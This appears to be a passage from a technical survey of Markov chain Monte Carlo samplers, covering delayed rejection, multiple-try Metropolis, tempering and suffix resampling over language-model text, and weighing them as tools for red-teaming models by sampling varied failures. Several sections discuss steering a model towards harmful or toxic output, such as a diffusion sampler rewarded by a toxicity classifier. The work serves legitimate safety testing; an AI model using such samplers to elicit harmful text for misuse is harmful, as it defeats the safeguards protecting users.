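*Eryn*, later software for LISA, includes delayed rejection as an option but uses another method, multiple-try, for its own analysis. Delayed rejection must make its attempts one after another, while multiple-try can score several candidates in parallel. This difference also matters for language models, which process prompts much more efficiently in batches.

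### Retrying with a smaller step

Much of the later work uses delayed rejection for a different problem. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo computes each of its long moves in small time steps. If the steps are too long for a sharply curved region, the computed path becomes inaccurate and the chain rejects the result. Modi and colleagues added retries that start from the same point and cover the same total travel time in steps two, five or ten times shorter.

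A standard test is Neal's funnel, a distribution with a very narrow neck and a wide mouth, each holding half the probability. Steps short enough for the neck explore the mouth slowly. On the funnel, the retries made the sampler about four times as efficient per evaluation of the density and its slope. The largest typical gain was a factor of five, for one of the two unknowns in a problem that estimates a lighthouse's position from three flashes seen along the coast. On a model of financial volatility, where one step length suits the whole distribution, the retries made the sampler less efficient. Retrying only some of the time, and more often after a decisive rejection, removed the loss.

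Only one of their tests has two peaks, and the best settings doubled the efficiency there. But they placed the peaks close enough for ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to move between them. The lowest point between the peaks is only about 27 times less probable than the broader peak. They wanted to test the difficulty that arises when one peak is ten times as wide as the other.

Two follow-ups also focus on the step length. *Sampling from Multiscale Densities with Delayed Rejection Generalized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Turok, Modi and Carpenter, 2024) checks for rejection after every step, so that the sampler shortens only the steps that need it. On the funnel, this gave the lowest error with a million slope evaluations, while the error of the widely used No-U-Turn sampler stopped falling early. *ATLAS* (2024) uses the points on the rejected path to choose the step length for its second attempt.

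### Two levels of resolution at once

The 2026 sampler by Moursy and Pol maps gravitational waves across the sky, using timing data from pulsars, which are spinning stars that emit regular pulses. It proposes new maps by splitting and merging pixels. If a map is rejected, the sampler retries once, continuing from the rejected map, which is closer to crossing a valley between modes.

In simulations, the sampler moved freely among maps. One run visited about 47,000 of them, and chains that started from a coarse map and a finely divided one became indistinguishable within a few hundred steps. However, Moursy and Pol report no run without the retry, so it is unclear how much of this is due to delayed rejection.

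Another feature of the sampler may explain much of its success. Before proposing a new map, it searches for the pixel brightnesses that fit the data best and draws its proposal around them. Trias and colleagues had to give up this kind of uphill search, but it is harmless here because the best fit depends only on how the map divides the sky, not on how the chain reached that map. The reverse move can therefore use the same fits, which keeps the two directions in balance.

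## Several candidates per step, tempering and mode jumping

Unlike delayed rejection, multi-proposal samplers draw several candidates at once and move to at most one of them. For both methods, the gain from extra candidates has a fairly sharp mathematical limit, which helps explain why the measured gains in moving between separated peaks were so small.

### Multiple-try Metropolis

Liu, Liang and Wong published the best-known multi-proposal method, multiple-try Metropolis, in 2000. The user chooses the number of candidates K, a proposal distribution q and a weight function w. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Stereographic Multiple-Try Metropolis*, set out one step from the current state x:

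1. Draw K candidates independently from q(x, ·).
2. Pick one of them, y, with probability proportional to its weight w(x, y).
3. Draw K − 1 reference points from q(y, ·), and add x itself to this second group.
4. Let W(x) be the total weight of the candidates as seen from x, and W(y) the total weight of the second group as seen from y. Move to y with probability min{1, [π(y) q(y, x) w(y, x) / W(y)] / [π(x) q(x, y) w(x, y) / W(x)]}. Otherwise stay at x.

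The reference points correct for the choice in step 2. Picking the best of K candidates biases the chain towards high density, so the sampler has to account for the probability that a reverse move would pick x from its own K candidates. The reference points serve as the other K − 1 candidates in that reverse move. Scoring them takes K − 1 further density evaluations, and the chain never moves to any of them.

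A popular weight is the candidate's target density. With symmetric proposals, the acceptance probability is then the total density of the candidates divided by the total density of the second group, capped at 1. This can trap the chain in places it ought to leave. Suppose x has density 1, in arbitrary units, and the sampler draws nine candidates with density 1 and one with density 100. It will probably pick the one with density 100. But the nine reference points around that candidate may also have densities near 100. The acceptance probability is then 109/901, about 12%, whereas plain MH would always accept this uphill move.

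Caprio, Power and Wang (2025), in *Analysis of Multiple-try Metropolis via Poincaré inequalities*, prove that the problem gets worse with more candidates. For a bell-curve target and a random-walk proposal, the spectral gap shrinks to zero as K grows. They recommend the weight √(π(y)/π(x)) instead. In the example, this weight changes the ratio to 19/9.1, so the chain always accepts the move.

No weight function helps if the proposals can't reach past the valley. In the three-state chain, with a valley V between peaks A and B, every candidate from A is V. The candidates therefore all have the same weight, the acceptance probability stays at 1/49, and crossing takes 100 steps on average, however many candidates each step draws. With ten candidates, each step takes 19 evaluations.

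### Choosing from a common pool

Generalised Metropolis-Hastings, which Tjelmeland introduced in 2004, needs no reference points. It pools the current state with the K candidates and picks the next state from that pool. The chance of picking each state is proportional to its target density times the probability that a chain at that state would have proposed all the others.

That second factor can be tiny, so users normally choose proposals that make it the same for every member. One way is to draw a hidden centre near x and then draw all K candidates around the centre. Seen from the centre, x is just another point of the same kind, and the chance of picking each member depends only on its density. (With text, the centre could be an opening that the model continues K times.)

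A step now takes K evaluations instead of 2K − 1, but the candidates cluster around the same centre and cover less of the space. *Mad Props* (Glatt-Holtz, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sampler whose selection rule is capped at 1, like the one in MH, is equivalent to choosing at random among single-proposal methods. The cap removes the best candidates' advantage over those that are merely good enough.

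### At most K times as fast

*On the fundamental limitations of multiproposal Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Pozza and Zanella, 2024) proves a limit on methods that draw K candidates and then move to one of them or stay put. The result allows any dependence among the candidates and any selection rule that keeps detailed balance.

They compare such a chain with a matching single-proposal chain. Write Qᵢ(x, y) for the probability that the i-th candidate from x is y. The matching chain proposes from the average of these K distributions, Q̃(x, y), and applies the ordinary MH rule. The theorem says that the multi-proposal chain is at most K times as likely as the matching chain to move from x to any other state y. Its spectral gap is therefore at most K times as large. (Their version of the gap ignores negative eigenvalues.)

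The proof bounds the flow from x to y in two ways. The chain can move from x to y only if at least one candidate is y, which has probability at most the sum of the Qᵢ(x, y), or K Q̃(x, y). So this flow is at most K π(x) Q̃(x, y). By detailed balance it equals the return flow, which is at most K π(y) Q̃(y, x). The flow is therefore at most the smaller of these two bounds, which equals K times the flow of the matching chain.

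If a step with K candidates takes at least K evaluations, a sampler on a single processor never gains from the extra candidates. Caprio and colleagues reach the same conclusion by bounding the effect of each extra candidate. In multiple-try Metropolis with independent candidates, going from K − 1 to K multiplies the gap by at most K/(K − 1). A second candidate can at most double the gap, and an eleventh can increase it by at most 10%.

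Even on parallel hardware, where a K-fold gain in time would be excellent, the gain is much smaller for log-concave targets (those whose log density curves downwards everywhere, so they have a single peak). Extra candidates allow only slightly longer steps. Pozza and Zanella show that with random-walk proposals in d dimensions, the gap of the best-tuned sampler is at most a constant times (log K + log d)²/d. A single-proposal chain already achieves a gap of order 1/d, so the gain is at most of order (log K)².

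In their simulations on a 50-dimensional regression problem, five multi-proposal samplers did even worse. The average squared jump length grew no faster than 1 + log K, where K is the number of candidates per step. At that rate, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the average squared jump length by 2.4 but requires 100 times as many evaluations.

A target with separated peaks is not log-concave, so the logarithmic limit doesn't apply to crossings between peaks. If one candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on an unknown peak, a thousand independent candidates have about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Pozza and Zanella also cite a case in statistical model selection where a lower bound on the gap grows in proportion to K.

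However, a thousand separate chains would also make a thousand guesses at a time. A statistician may still prefer one fast chain, because each separate chain has to run until its starting point no longer affects its samples. A red-teamer who wants coverage needs only one chain to find the new failure, so separate chains should do about as well, and they are simpler to run.

Others are more optimistic about multi-proposal methods. Glatt-Holtz and colleagues say these methods have been especially useful for targets with several peaks, and mention a run with 100,000 candidates per step on an extremely multimodal example. In *On the mixing properties of some preconditioned multiproposal Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Carigi, Glatt-Holtz and colleagues (2026) call Pozza and Zanella's view "rather cautious". They prove that two such samplers converge at a rate that gets no worse as the dimension or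 the number of candidates increases. In their experiments, more candidates could also shorten the warm-up period and make the sampler less sensitive to tuning. These results are consistent with the K-fold limit, which still allows a large gain when K is 100,000 and the hardware can score all the candidates at once.

### Delayed rejection under the same limit

The theorem also applies to delayed rejection, although Pozza and Zanella don't state this and it is derived here from their result. A delayed-rejection sampler could draw both candidates, y₁ and y₂, at the start of every step and ignore y₂ whenever it accepts y₁, without changing how the chain behaves. It would select y₁ with probability α₁(x, y₁) and y₂ with probability [1 − α₁(x, y₁)] α₂(x, y₁, y₂), and the theorem allows this kind of selection rule. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so K attempts can speed up convergence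 at most K-fold compared with the matching chain.

In the three-state example, the matching chain proposes V half of the time from either peak and the other peak the rest of the time. It needs 2 density evaluations on average to get from A to B, while delayed rejection needs about 2.02. The improvement over the plain chain's 100 evaluations therefore comes entirely from proposing the far peak, not from waiting for a rejection first.

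Delayed rejection doesn't have to evaluate y₂ when it accepts y₁, which the argument about computation leaves out. If the chain accepts a fraction a of its first candidates, a step with up to two attempts takes 2 − a evaluations on average. The gain per evaluation is then at most a factor of 2/(2 − a). That is an improvement of at most 13% at the usual acceptance rate of 23.4%, and at most 2% in the three-state chain, where a is 4%.

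A more serious qualification is that the matching chain may be impossible to run, because it requires the total probability of proposing y₂ from x, summed over every possible y₁. Delayed rejection avoids this sum by treating each path through y₁ separately.

But a small change to the matching chain gets round this. Before each step, toss a coin. On heads, make an ordinary MH step with the first proposal distribution. On tails, draw y₁ without evaluating its density, draw y₂ from q₂(x, y₁, ·), and accept y₂ with probability

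min{1, [π(y₂) q₁(y₂, y₁) q₂(y₂, y₁, x)] / [π(x) q₁(x, y₁) q₂(x, y₁, y₂)]}.

This is the second-stage formula of delayed rejection without the two factors for rejecting y₁. Those factors are at most 1, so leaving them out can only increase the flow between x and y₂ through each y₁. Delayed rejection is therefore at most twice as likely as the coin-tossing chain to make any given move. The coin-tossing chain evaluates only one density per step and needs no proposal probabilities beyond those delayed rejection uses.

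The exception is a second proposal that depends on the density at y₁ as well as its location. The coin-tossing chain would then also have to evaluate y₁ on tails, which raises its average to 1.5 evaluations per step. If the chain rejects nearly all its first candidates, delayed rejection could be up to about 50% more efficient. In red-teaming, a delayed second attempt therefore has a real chance of improving efficiency only if it uses the score of the first, for example by staying close to an attempt that nearly succeeded.

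The same reasoning helps explain the gravitational-wave experiment by Trias and colleagues. Their sampler's speed-up is at most 2.999, the average number of attempts it allows per step. This is also the number of evaluations per step if every sequence runs to the end. The matching chain would make a bold proposal two thirds of the time, as their chain B does. Delayed rejection beat chain B by 14% per evaluation. The theorem limits the variance of a slowly mixing chain in almost the same way as its gap, so a difference of this size probably comes from chance, from sequences that ended early, or from details of how the two samplers drew their jumps.

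### Parallel tempering

Better proposals matter more than extra attempts, and parallel tempering gets them from easier versions of the target. It runs several chains at once, each on the density π raised to a power β between 0 and 1. When β is below 1, π^β has its peaks in the same places as π, but the peaks are lower and the valleys shallower. A chain with a small β is called hot. The chain with β = 1 is called cold, and it is the only one that samples the real target.

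Each chain usually moves independently, but occasionally the sampler proposes swapping the states of two neighbouring chains. If one chain has power β and state x, and the other has a lower power β′ and state x′, the sampler accepts the swap with probability min{1, [π(x′)/π(x)]^(β − β′)}. The unknown normalising constant of π cancels here too.

In the three-state chain, a copy with β = 0.1 has a 27% probability of being in the valley instead of 2%, and the average crossing time falls from 100 steps to about 7.5. When the hot copy has reached B and the cold one is still at A, the sampler always accepts a swap because A and B have equal density. The swap moves the cold copy to B without requiring anyone to know B's location in advance.

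Real problems need several intermediate values of β, because a swap between very different chains rarely succeeds. According to Łatuszyński and colleagues, the recommended spacing is the one at which the sampler accepts about 23.4% of swaps. With L chains and randomly chosen swaps, a state needs on the order of L² swap attempts to move from the hottest chain to the coldest. A newer scheme that alternates between two fixed sets of swaps can reduce this to the order of L.

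The main weakness of tempering is that narrow peaks can lose almost all their probability when the target is hot. Raising a density to a small power β favours broad peaks over tall ones. If two bell-shaped peaks in d dimensions have equal probability and the narrow one is r times as wide as the broad one, heating changes the ratio of the narrow peak's probability to the broad peak's to r^(d(1 − β)). For example, if the narrow peak has half the variance of the broad one, r is about 0.71, and in 64 dimensions a copy with β = 0.1 would give the narrow peak only about two billionths of the broad peak's probability. The hot chain would practically never find the narrow peak, so it would have no samples from it to pass to the cold chain.

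Łatuszyński and colleagues ran a test with two peaks of this kind. An adaptive version of parallel tempering estimated the average well up to 32 dimensions, but its accuracy declined sharply at 64, where the run took 205 minutes. Plain random-walk Metropolis sampled only one of the two peaks even in four dimensions. When the peaks have equal widths, by contrast, parallel tempering provably mixes in time polynomial in the dimension, as long as the hot chain moves easily between the peaks and the cold chain moves easily within them.

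Tempering would tend to miss failures that depend on one exact wording, because these would be narrow peaks in the target, while failures that persist across many paraphrases would be broad ones. Heating the whole target would also flatten the part that keeps the text natural, which could lead the sampler into gibberish, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish. It therefore makes more sense to heat only the part that measures harm.

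### Going down in order to come up

A sampler can also enter the valley on purpose. Tak, Meng and van Dyk (2016), in *A Repelling-Attracting Metropolis Algorithm for Multimodality*, build each proposal from a forced move downhill followed by a forced move uphill:

1. From x, draw points from a symmetric proposal distribution until the sampler accepts one, x′, with probability min{1, π(x)/π(x′)}. This is the Metropolis ratio upside down, so it favours low density.
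2. From x′, draw points until the sampler accepts one, y, with the normal probability min{1, π(y)/π(x′)}.
3. From y, make another forced downhill move to an extra point z′.
4. Accept or reject y in a final test.

The third step looks odd, because the chain never uses z′ as a sample. It is there because the MH ratio for the combined move depends on how often a downhill proposal succeeds from x and from y, and nobody can compute those averages. Tak and colleagues solve this by keeping an extra point alongside the state at all times. If z is the extra point that belongs to x, the final acceptance probability is

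min{1, [π(y) × min{1, π(x)/π(z)}] / [π(x) × min{1, π(y)/π(z′)}]}.

When both extra points have lower density than the states they belong to, as is usual, the acceptance probability is min{1, π(y)/π(x)}, which doesn't depend on the depth of the valley.

They describe the forced moves as a special case of delayed rejection in which every attempt uses the same proposal distribution. Their main test of scale has eight equally probable peaks in 3 to 11 dimensions. The samplers were given two of the peaks at the start and used them to set their step length. All three methods had the same number of density evaluations, between about 3.3 million and 5.4 million per chain.

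| Dimensions | Unknown peaks found, of 6: plain Metropolis | Repelling-attracting | Parallel tempering | Error in peak frequencies: plain Metropolis | Repelling-attracting | Parallel tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.058 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.075 |
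| 11 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.512 | 0.267 | 0.108 |

(By the definition printed in the paper, the error could never exceed 0.22, so the figures must be on some other scale. The comparison between methods should still hold.)

The forced moves roughly halve plain Metropolis's error at 11 dimensions, but they hardly change the number of peaks found. Most of the benefit comes from visiting known peaks in the right proportions, which matters less for coverage. The method also performs worse than parallel tempering from 7 dimensions on. Uphill points get harder to find as dimensions are added, and the average number of uphill proposals per step rises from 4.2 to 8.4.

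The published method also requires symmetric proposals. A language model's rewrites would usually not be symmetric, because the model is much more likely to turn an odd sentence into an ordinary one than the reverse.

*Repelling-Attracting Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Vishwanath and Tak, 2024) replaces the random downhill and uphill moves with the path of a simulated particle. The particle moves away from high density in the first half of its path and back towards it in the second. The user sets only one extra number, a coefficient of friction. The method is meant for high-dimensional targets, but it needs the slope of the density at every point, so it cannot be used on text.

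### Jumping first and then climbing

Mode jumping keeps the uphill climb that Trias and colleagues had to give up, and computes a separate one for the return trip. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe the original version, which Tjelmeland and Hegstad published in 2001. From x, the sampler:

1. makes a very long random jump, δ, and lands at x + δ;
2. climbs from there to the nearest peak;
3. fits a bell curve to the peak, using the curvature of the log density, and draws the proposal y from it;
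4. makes the opposite jump from y to y − δ, climbs to the nearest peak from there, and fits a second bell curve;
5. uses the density of x under the second bell curve as the probability of the return proposal in the MH ratio.

If y − δ lies on the slopes of the peak that x came from, the second bell curve will cover x, and the chain has a good chance of accepting y. If the climb leads to another peak, x will be far out in the tail of the curve and the chain will almost certainly reject the move.

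Each attempted jump therefore takes two full optimisations, one of them only to calculate a probability. The sampler also doesn't record the peaks it has found, so it may climb the same ones repeatedly. In high dimensions, the bell curve has to fit the peak almost exactly, as with any direct jump between known peaks.

Later versions address some of these problems. The Jumping Adaptive Multimodal Sampler (JAMS) searches for the peaks before the main run, then learns each peak's shape from the chain's samples. In the two-peak test, it was still almost exact in 64 dimensions and took 26 minutes. The Annealed Leap-Point Sampler raises the density to powers greater than 1, which sharpens each peak and makes it look more like a bell curve. It jumps only between these sharpened peaks.

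These samplers can't jump to a peak that their searches have missed, and most of them need derivatives. Łatuszyński and colleagues note that most mode-jumping methods can't handle discrete distributions. For those, the researchers turn to Wang-Landau sampling, which pushes the chain towards levels of density it has rarely visited. A red-teamer could replace the climb with a search over edits to a text, but each search might take hundreds of calls to the target model, and the original version would need a second search for the reverse jump. A red-teamer who wants coverage can skip the second search, because a new failure found by the first can be recorded whether or not the chain would have accepted the jump.

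## Running a Markov chain over text

Most methods for jumping between modes need the gradient of the density, which a distribution over text does not have. A sampler for text can instead make a long move by deleting the end of a text and having a language model write a new ending that fits the beginning. Several recent MH samplers work this way, and their developers have mostly used them to improve small models' answers to math, science and programming questions.

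### Suffix resampling

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text x gives the probability of the whole text, p(x). Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use these probabilities to run MH on whole texts. From the current text x, one step goes like this:

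1. Choose a position in the text at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Keep everything before this cut and have the model write the rest again, which gives a candidate text y.
3. Accept y with the usual MH probability. Otherwise stay at x.

In the MH ratio, q(x, y) is the probability that the model writes the new ending after the shared beginning, and q(y, x) is the probability that it writes the old one. Both are products of next-token probabilities, so the sampler can compute them easily. The chain can get from any text to any other because the cut sometimes falls at the start of the text.

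The target in these experiments is the power distribution, in which π(x) is proportional to p(x)^α for some α above 1. Karan and Du mostly use α = 4, so a text that is twice as probable as another under the model is 16 times as probable under π. They chose this target because texts that are probable under the model are more often correct. A red-teamer would also need to include a factor for harm in the target, but could use the same moves.

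Sampling at a low temperature, a standard setting on language models, is similar to sampling from the power distribution, but it raises each next-token probability to the power α separately, without accounting for the text that could follow. Suppose one text starts with A and has probability 0.4, while three texts start with B and have probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 0.6², so it starts with B 69% of the time. The power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², so it starts with A 57% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete text.

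Karan and Du sample proposals at low temperature and use MH to correct for the difference from the target distribution. The acceptance ratio simplifies if the temperature is exactly 1/α. Let Z be the sum of p^α over all possible next tokens at a given position. The probability of proposing an ending is then its p^α divided by the product of its Z values. The p^α terms cancel against the target, so the acceptance ratio is the product of the Z values along the new ending divided by the same product along the old one. Z is close to 1 where the model is almost certain of the next token. Where two tokens are equally likely and α = 4, Z is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, so one additional choice of this kind in the new ending makes the acceptance ratio eight times smaller.

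A chain that starts from a poor full-length text could take a long time to improve it. Karan and Du therefore build the text up in blocks of 192 tokens and run ten MH steps after adding each block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with the MH sampler. Lowering the temperature alone gave about three quarters of the gain. Reinforcement learning on similar problems brought the same model to 78.5%. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the sampler got 57.3% right, compared with 53.7% for reinforcement learning.

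The sampler generated nearly nine times as many tokens on MATH500 as ordinary sampling. Accuracy stopped rising at about ten steps per block, which could mean that the chain had converged or was stuck.

### Valleys in text

A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction may both be probable texts, but a proof that starts as one and ends as the other is improbable. A sampler that changed one word at a time would have to pass through these improbable mixtures to get from one method to the other. Suffix resampling can switch methods in a single step if it cuts the text no later than the point where the method is chosen. A later cut keeps the method and changes only the details.

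Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, note that such cuts are rare. If the choice falls at token 10 of a 500-token text, only 2% of uniformly chosen cuts revisit it. The sampler therefore rarely proposes a crossing, whereas in the three-state chain it kept proposing the valley and rejecting it.

Building the text up in blocks helps somewhat, because the early tokens make up a larger share of a short text. With Karan and Du's settings, a text of 500 tokens gets ten steps at a length of 192 tokens, ten at 384 and ten at full length. About 37% of runs would still never revisit token 10. Even a run that revisits it may not cross, because the model may make the same choice again or the chain may reject the new text.

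### Cutting at decision points

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Entropy-Cut MH, cuts more often where there is a real choice between continuations. They detect these choices using entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy often stays high for a while after an important choice, so they look for places where it has just risen. If h(t) is the entropy at position t, the jump is Δ(t) = h(t) − h(t − 1), or zero if the entropy fell. The sampler cuts at t with probability proportional to Δ(t)^β. They set β to 4, so a position with twice the jump of another is 16 times as likely to be cut.

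These cuts depend on the current text, so the acceptance rule has to correct for this. If the sampler would cut the new text at this position half as often as it cuts the old one, the acceptance ratio is halved. Strictly, every position also needs a nonzero chance of a cut, or the chain might be unable to reach some texts. The entropies require no extra model calls, because scoring the text already produces them.

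To test the rule, Zhou and colleagues cut answers to MATH500 problems at positions with large and small entropy jumps, and had the model rewrite the ending 16 times from each cut. The number of different final answers divided by the number of rewrites was 0.63 for cuts at the largest jumps and 0.47 for cuts at the smallest. The rule finds places that matter more, but the difference is modest, and even cuts at the smallest jumps often changed the answer.

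The theorem for Entropy-Cut MH assumes a simplified setting. The possible texts form a tree in which most positions allow only one next token, and every complete text passes through k real choices. Entropy jumps occur only at these choices and are all the same size. Each complete text's probability is within a factor of e^η of the others' average. Under these conditions, Entropy-Cut MH comes within a distance ε of its target in at most a constant times e^(2η) × k × log(1/ε) steps. With uniform cuts, the number of steps needed is at least proportional to T/b, where T is the length of the text in tokens and b is the position of the first choice, assumed to lie in the first half.

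The case where η is zero shows why. On average, one cut in k falls on the first choice, and rewriting everything from there gives a fresh draw from the target. In a 500-token text with five choices, the first at token 10, getting a fresh draw takes five steps on average instead of 50.

However, the theorem mostly assumes that rejections are rare. If all texts are about equally probable, the chain accepts nearly everything it proposes, so the only remaining difficulty is choosing the right cut. But long texts can differ enormously in probability. With η = 10, the factor e^(2η) is about 485 million, which makes the bound uninformative.

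Zhou and colleagues compared the two cutting rules on five models and four sets of problems, and Entropy-Cut MH scored higher in all 20 cases. The gains were usually small, ranging from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points with a median of 0.9. The largest was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.0%.

### A ladder of powers

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, instead apply parallel tempering to the power distribution. In their method, Parallel Power Tempering, each chain resamples suffixes with its own value of α, and neighbouring chains sometimes swap whole texts. Suppose one chain has power a and text x, and the next has a higher power b and text x′. The usual swap probability is then

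min{1, [p(x)/p(x′)]^(b − a)}.

The sampler always swaps the two chains' texts if the flatter chain holds the more probable one. If the flatter chain's text is half as probable as the other and the powers are 2 and 4, the probability of a swap is 25%. The sampler has already computed both texts' probabilities, so a swap takes almost no computation. The chain with the highest power supplies the final answer.

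Because this ladder never uses a power below 1, tempering does not lead the sampler into gibberish. At a power of 1, the target is the model's own distribution, so a fresh draw is ordinary text. This limits red-teaming because even the flattest chain explores no more widely than ordinary sampling, and the kinds of text that the model almost never writes will hardly appear in any chain.

While building the sampler, Theodoropoulos and colleagues found a fault in Karan and Du's implementation. When it rewrote the ending of a text, the new text could be shorter than the current one but never longer, which breaks detailed balance.

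They show the effect with a vocabulary of two tokens, *a* and an end marker, each with probability 1/2 at every position. A text has at most two tokens, and α is 2. The target then gives probability 2/3 to the end marker alone, 1/6 to *a* followed by the end marker, and 1/6 to two *a*'s. The faulty sampler eventually shortens its text to one token and can't lengthen it again. In the long run, it spends half its time on the end marker alone and half on an unfinished *a*, which has probability 0 under the target. Its total variation distance from the target, which can range from 0 to 1, settles at 1/2.

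The fix is to always let the rewrite run to the full permitted length. In the example, the distance after N steps is then (2/3) × (5/8)^N, which is less than 0.01 after ten steps. Neither more MH steps nor tempering would have fixed the original version, since short texts stay short when chains swap them. In red-teaming, the same fault could trap a chain in brief refusals.

The full method equalled or beat all the other samplers, and a reinforcement-learning-trained version of each smaller model, in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Two comparisons at equal computation with the model Qwen3-8B are more informative. One gave all the computation to a single chain, and the other ran the same number of chains without swaps. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

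| Share of correct answers (%) | Ordinary sampling | One longer chain | Several chains, no swaps | Parallel Power Tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA | 55.8 | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME | 72.7 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.1 | 54.9 | not tested | 58.4 |

Swapping improved the score every time, including on a smaller model, but the gains were small in absolute terms. It added five correct answers on the 198-question version of GPQA and one on the 60 problems of AIME.

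### Convergence or search

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that samplers of this kind improve answers by searching for probable texts and keeping the best ones they find, without getting close to the power distribution. That would matter for delayed rejection, whose main theoretical advantage is drawing better samples from a given target.

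Their evidence on MH comes from runs of 400 steps. As they raised α, the chains explored less and stayed on a few highly probable texts. Almost every proposal the chains accepted was more probable than the current text, much like in hill climbing.

The acceptance rule predicts this if the model writes proposals at its ordinary temperature. The acceptance ratio is then [p(y)/p(x)]^(α − 1), so the chain always accepts a more probable text. With α = 4, it accepts a text 1,000 times less probable about once in a billion attempts. With low-temperature proposals, the ratio depends on the Z values instead, and the chain can reject even a more probable text. Such chains can also get stuck, but the comparison with climbing is less exact.

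Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026) offer some independent support in *PreSTO*. They wanted to speed up Karan and Du's sampler by preparing several steps in advance, which works best when the outcomes are predictable. With various Qwen models, between 56% and 95% of the decisions they examined had an acceptance probability below 1% or above 99%. This shows that α = 4 leaves little room for the occasional step downhill that a chain needs to cross a valley. The chains weren't necessarily stuck, though, because some of these decisions were near-certain acceptances.

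Talwar and colleagues' accuracy comparison is less relevant to MH because it tests sequential Monte Carlo, which writes many texts in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones and drops the rest. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this method got 70.6% of the problems right. A much cruder rule, which kept the four most probable of 16 partial texts every 64 tokens, got 70.0%, so simple selection seems to explain most of sequential Monte Carlo's gain.

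Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for MH. They drew complete texts independently until they had used as many tokens as Entropy-Cut MH, then picked the text with the highest average log-probability per token. MH did better in all six tests against ordinary draws and in five of six against low-temperature draws, so it does something that picking the best of several drafts does not. But a search that keeps improving one draft could also beat independent drafts without ever converging. The swaps in Parallel Power Tempering, which always pass a more probable text up the ladder, could do the same.

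A more direct test is whether a closer match to the power distribution gives better answers. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to sample from that distribution directly, without a Markov chain. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. With Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse on MATH500 than sequential Monte Carlo (43.6% against 46.6%). The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into extremely short answers. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so very short texts can be the most probable. The approximate samplers did not collapse in this way only because they did not reach those texts.

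The critique is probably right that these chains do not converge, and the other two papers do not contradict it. It is a weaker argument against MH itself, which beat simple selection in most of Zhou and colleagues' tests. But if the chains do not converge, a better score from a more elaborate sampler is not evidence that it moves between modes more effectively.

### Several candidates at once

Multiple-try Metropolis can also use suffix resampling. Jiang and colleagues include such a sampler, MultiTryMH, in their experiments, but they study its speed rather than how well it explores. The closest test of what proposing several candidates adds was done on a different kind of model.

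Discrete diffusion language models start with a text in which every token is masked and fill in the tokens over many rounds. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies multiple-try Metropolis to these partly finished texts. The method, IterRef, masks some of the tokens again and has the model fill them in N times. It picks one of the N candidates and accepts it with probability min{1, exp(gain in reward / temperature)}. The reward is a score from a separate model, such as a toxicity classifier.

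Masking can remove tokens anywhere in the text, so IterRef can change an early choice and keep much of what follows, which suffix resampling can't do. But the remaining tokens may force the model to make the same choice again.

The paper's mathematics gives all N candidates the same chance of selection, so extra candidates add nothing, because picking one of several independent candidates at random is the same as drawing only one. The sampler reuses the pool after a rejection, but trying another independent candidate from the same starting point is the same as taking the next Metropolis-Hastings step.

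Lee and colleagues used the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to test how best to divide 32 candidates per round between the number of repeated steps and the number of candidates per step. Higher scores are better.

| Steps × candidates per step | Sentiment | Grammar | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 × 16 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 22.2 |
| 4 × 8 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 46.7 |
| 8 × 4 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 54.0 |
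| 16 × 2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 48.0 |
| 32 × 1 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 34.3 |

Taking many steps with a few candidates each worked best, and using all the candidates in one step was by far the worst choice. The poor result from a single step fits the general rule that K candidates can speed up a chain at most K-fold. It also fits equal selection chances, under which the first row amounts to a single MH step. But equal chances would make the last row the best, and it isn't. The description of the algorithm also mentions reward-weighted selection, so the program may have favoured candidates with higher rewards.

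In the toxicity test, IterRef steered the model towards toxic text, so this experiment is closer to red-teaming than the work on mathematics is. It used 15 prompts with 20 texts each and measured only how toxic the texts were, so a sampler would not have scored worse for producing the same toxic text every time.

### Testing for variety

The experiments with the power distribution have a similar limitation, because they measure reasoning accuracy and not the variety of failures. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so a sampler can score perfectly by finding a good mode and staying there. A red-teamer wants the sampler to leave that mode and find other kinds of failure.

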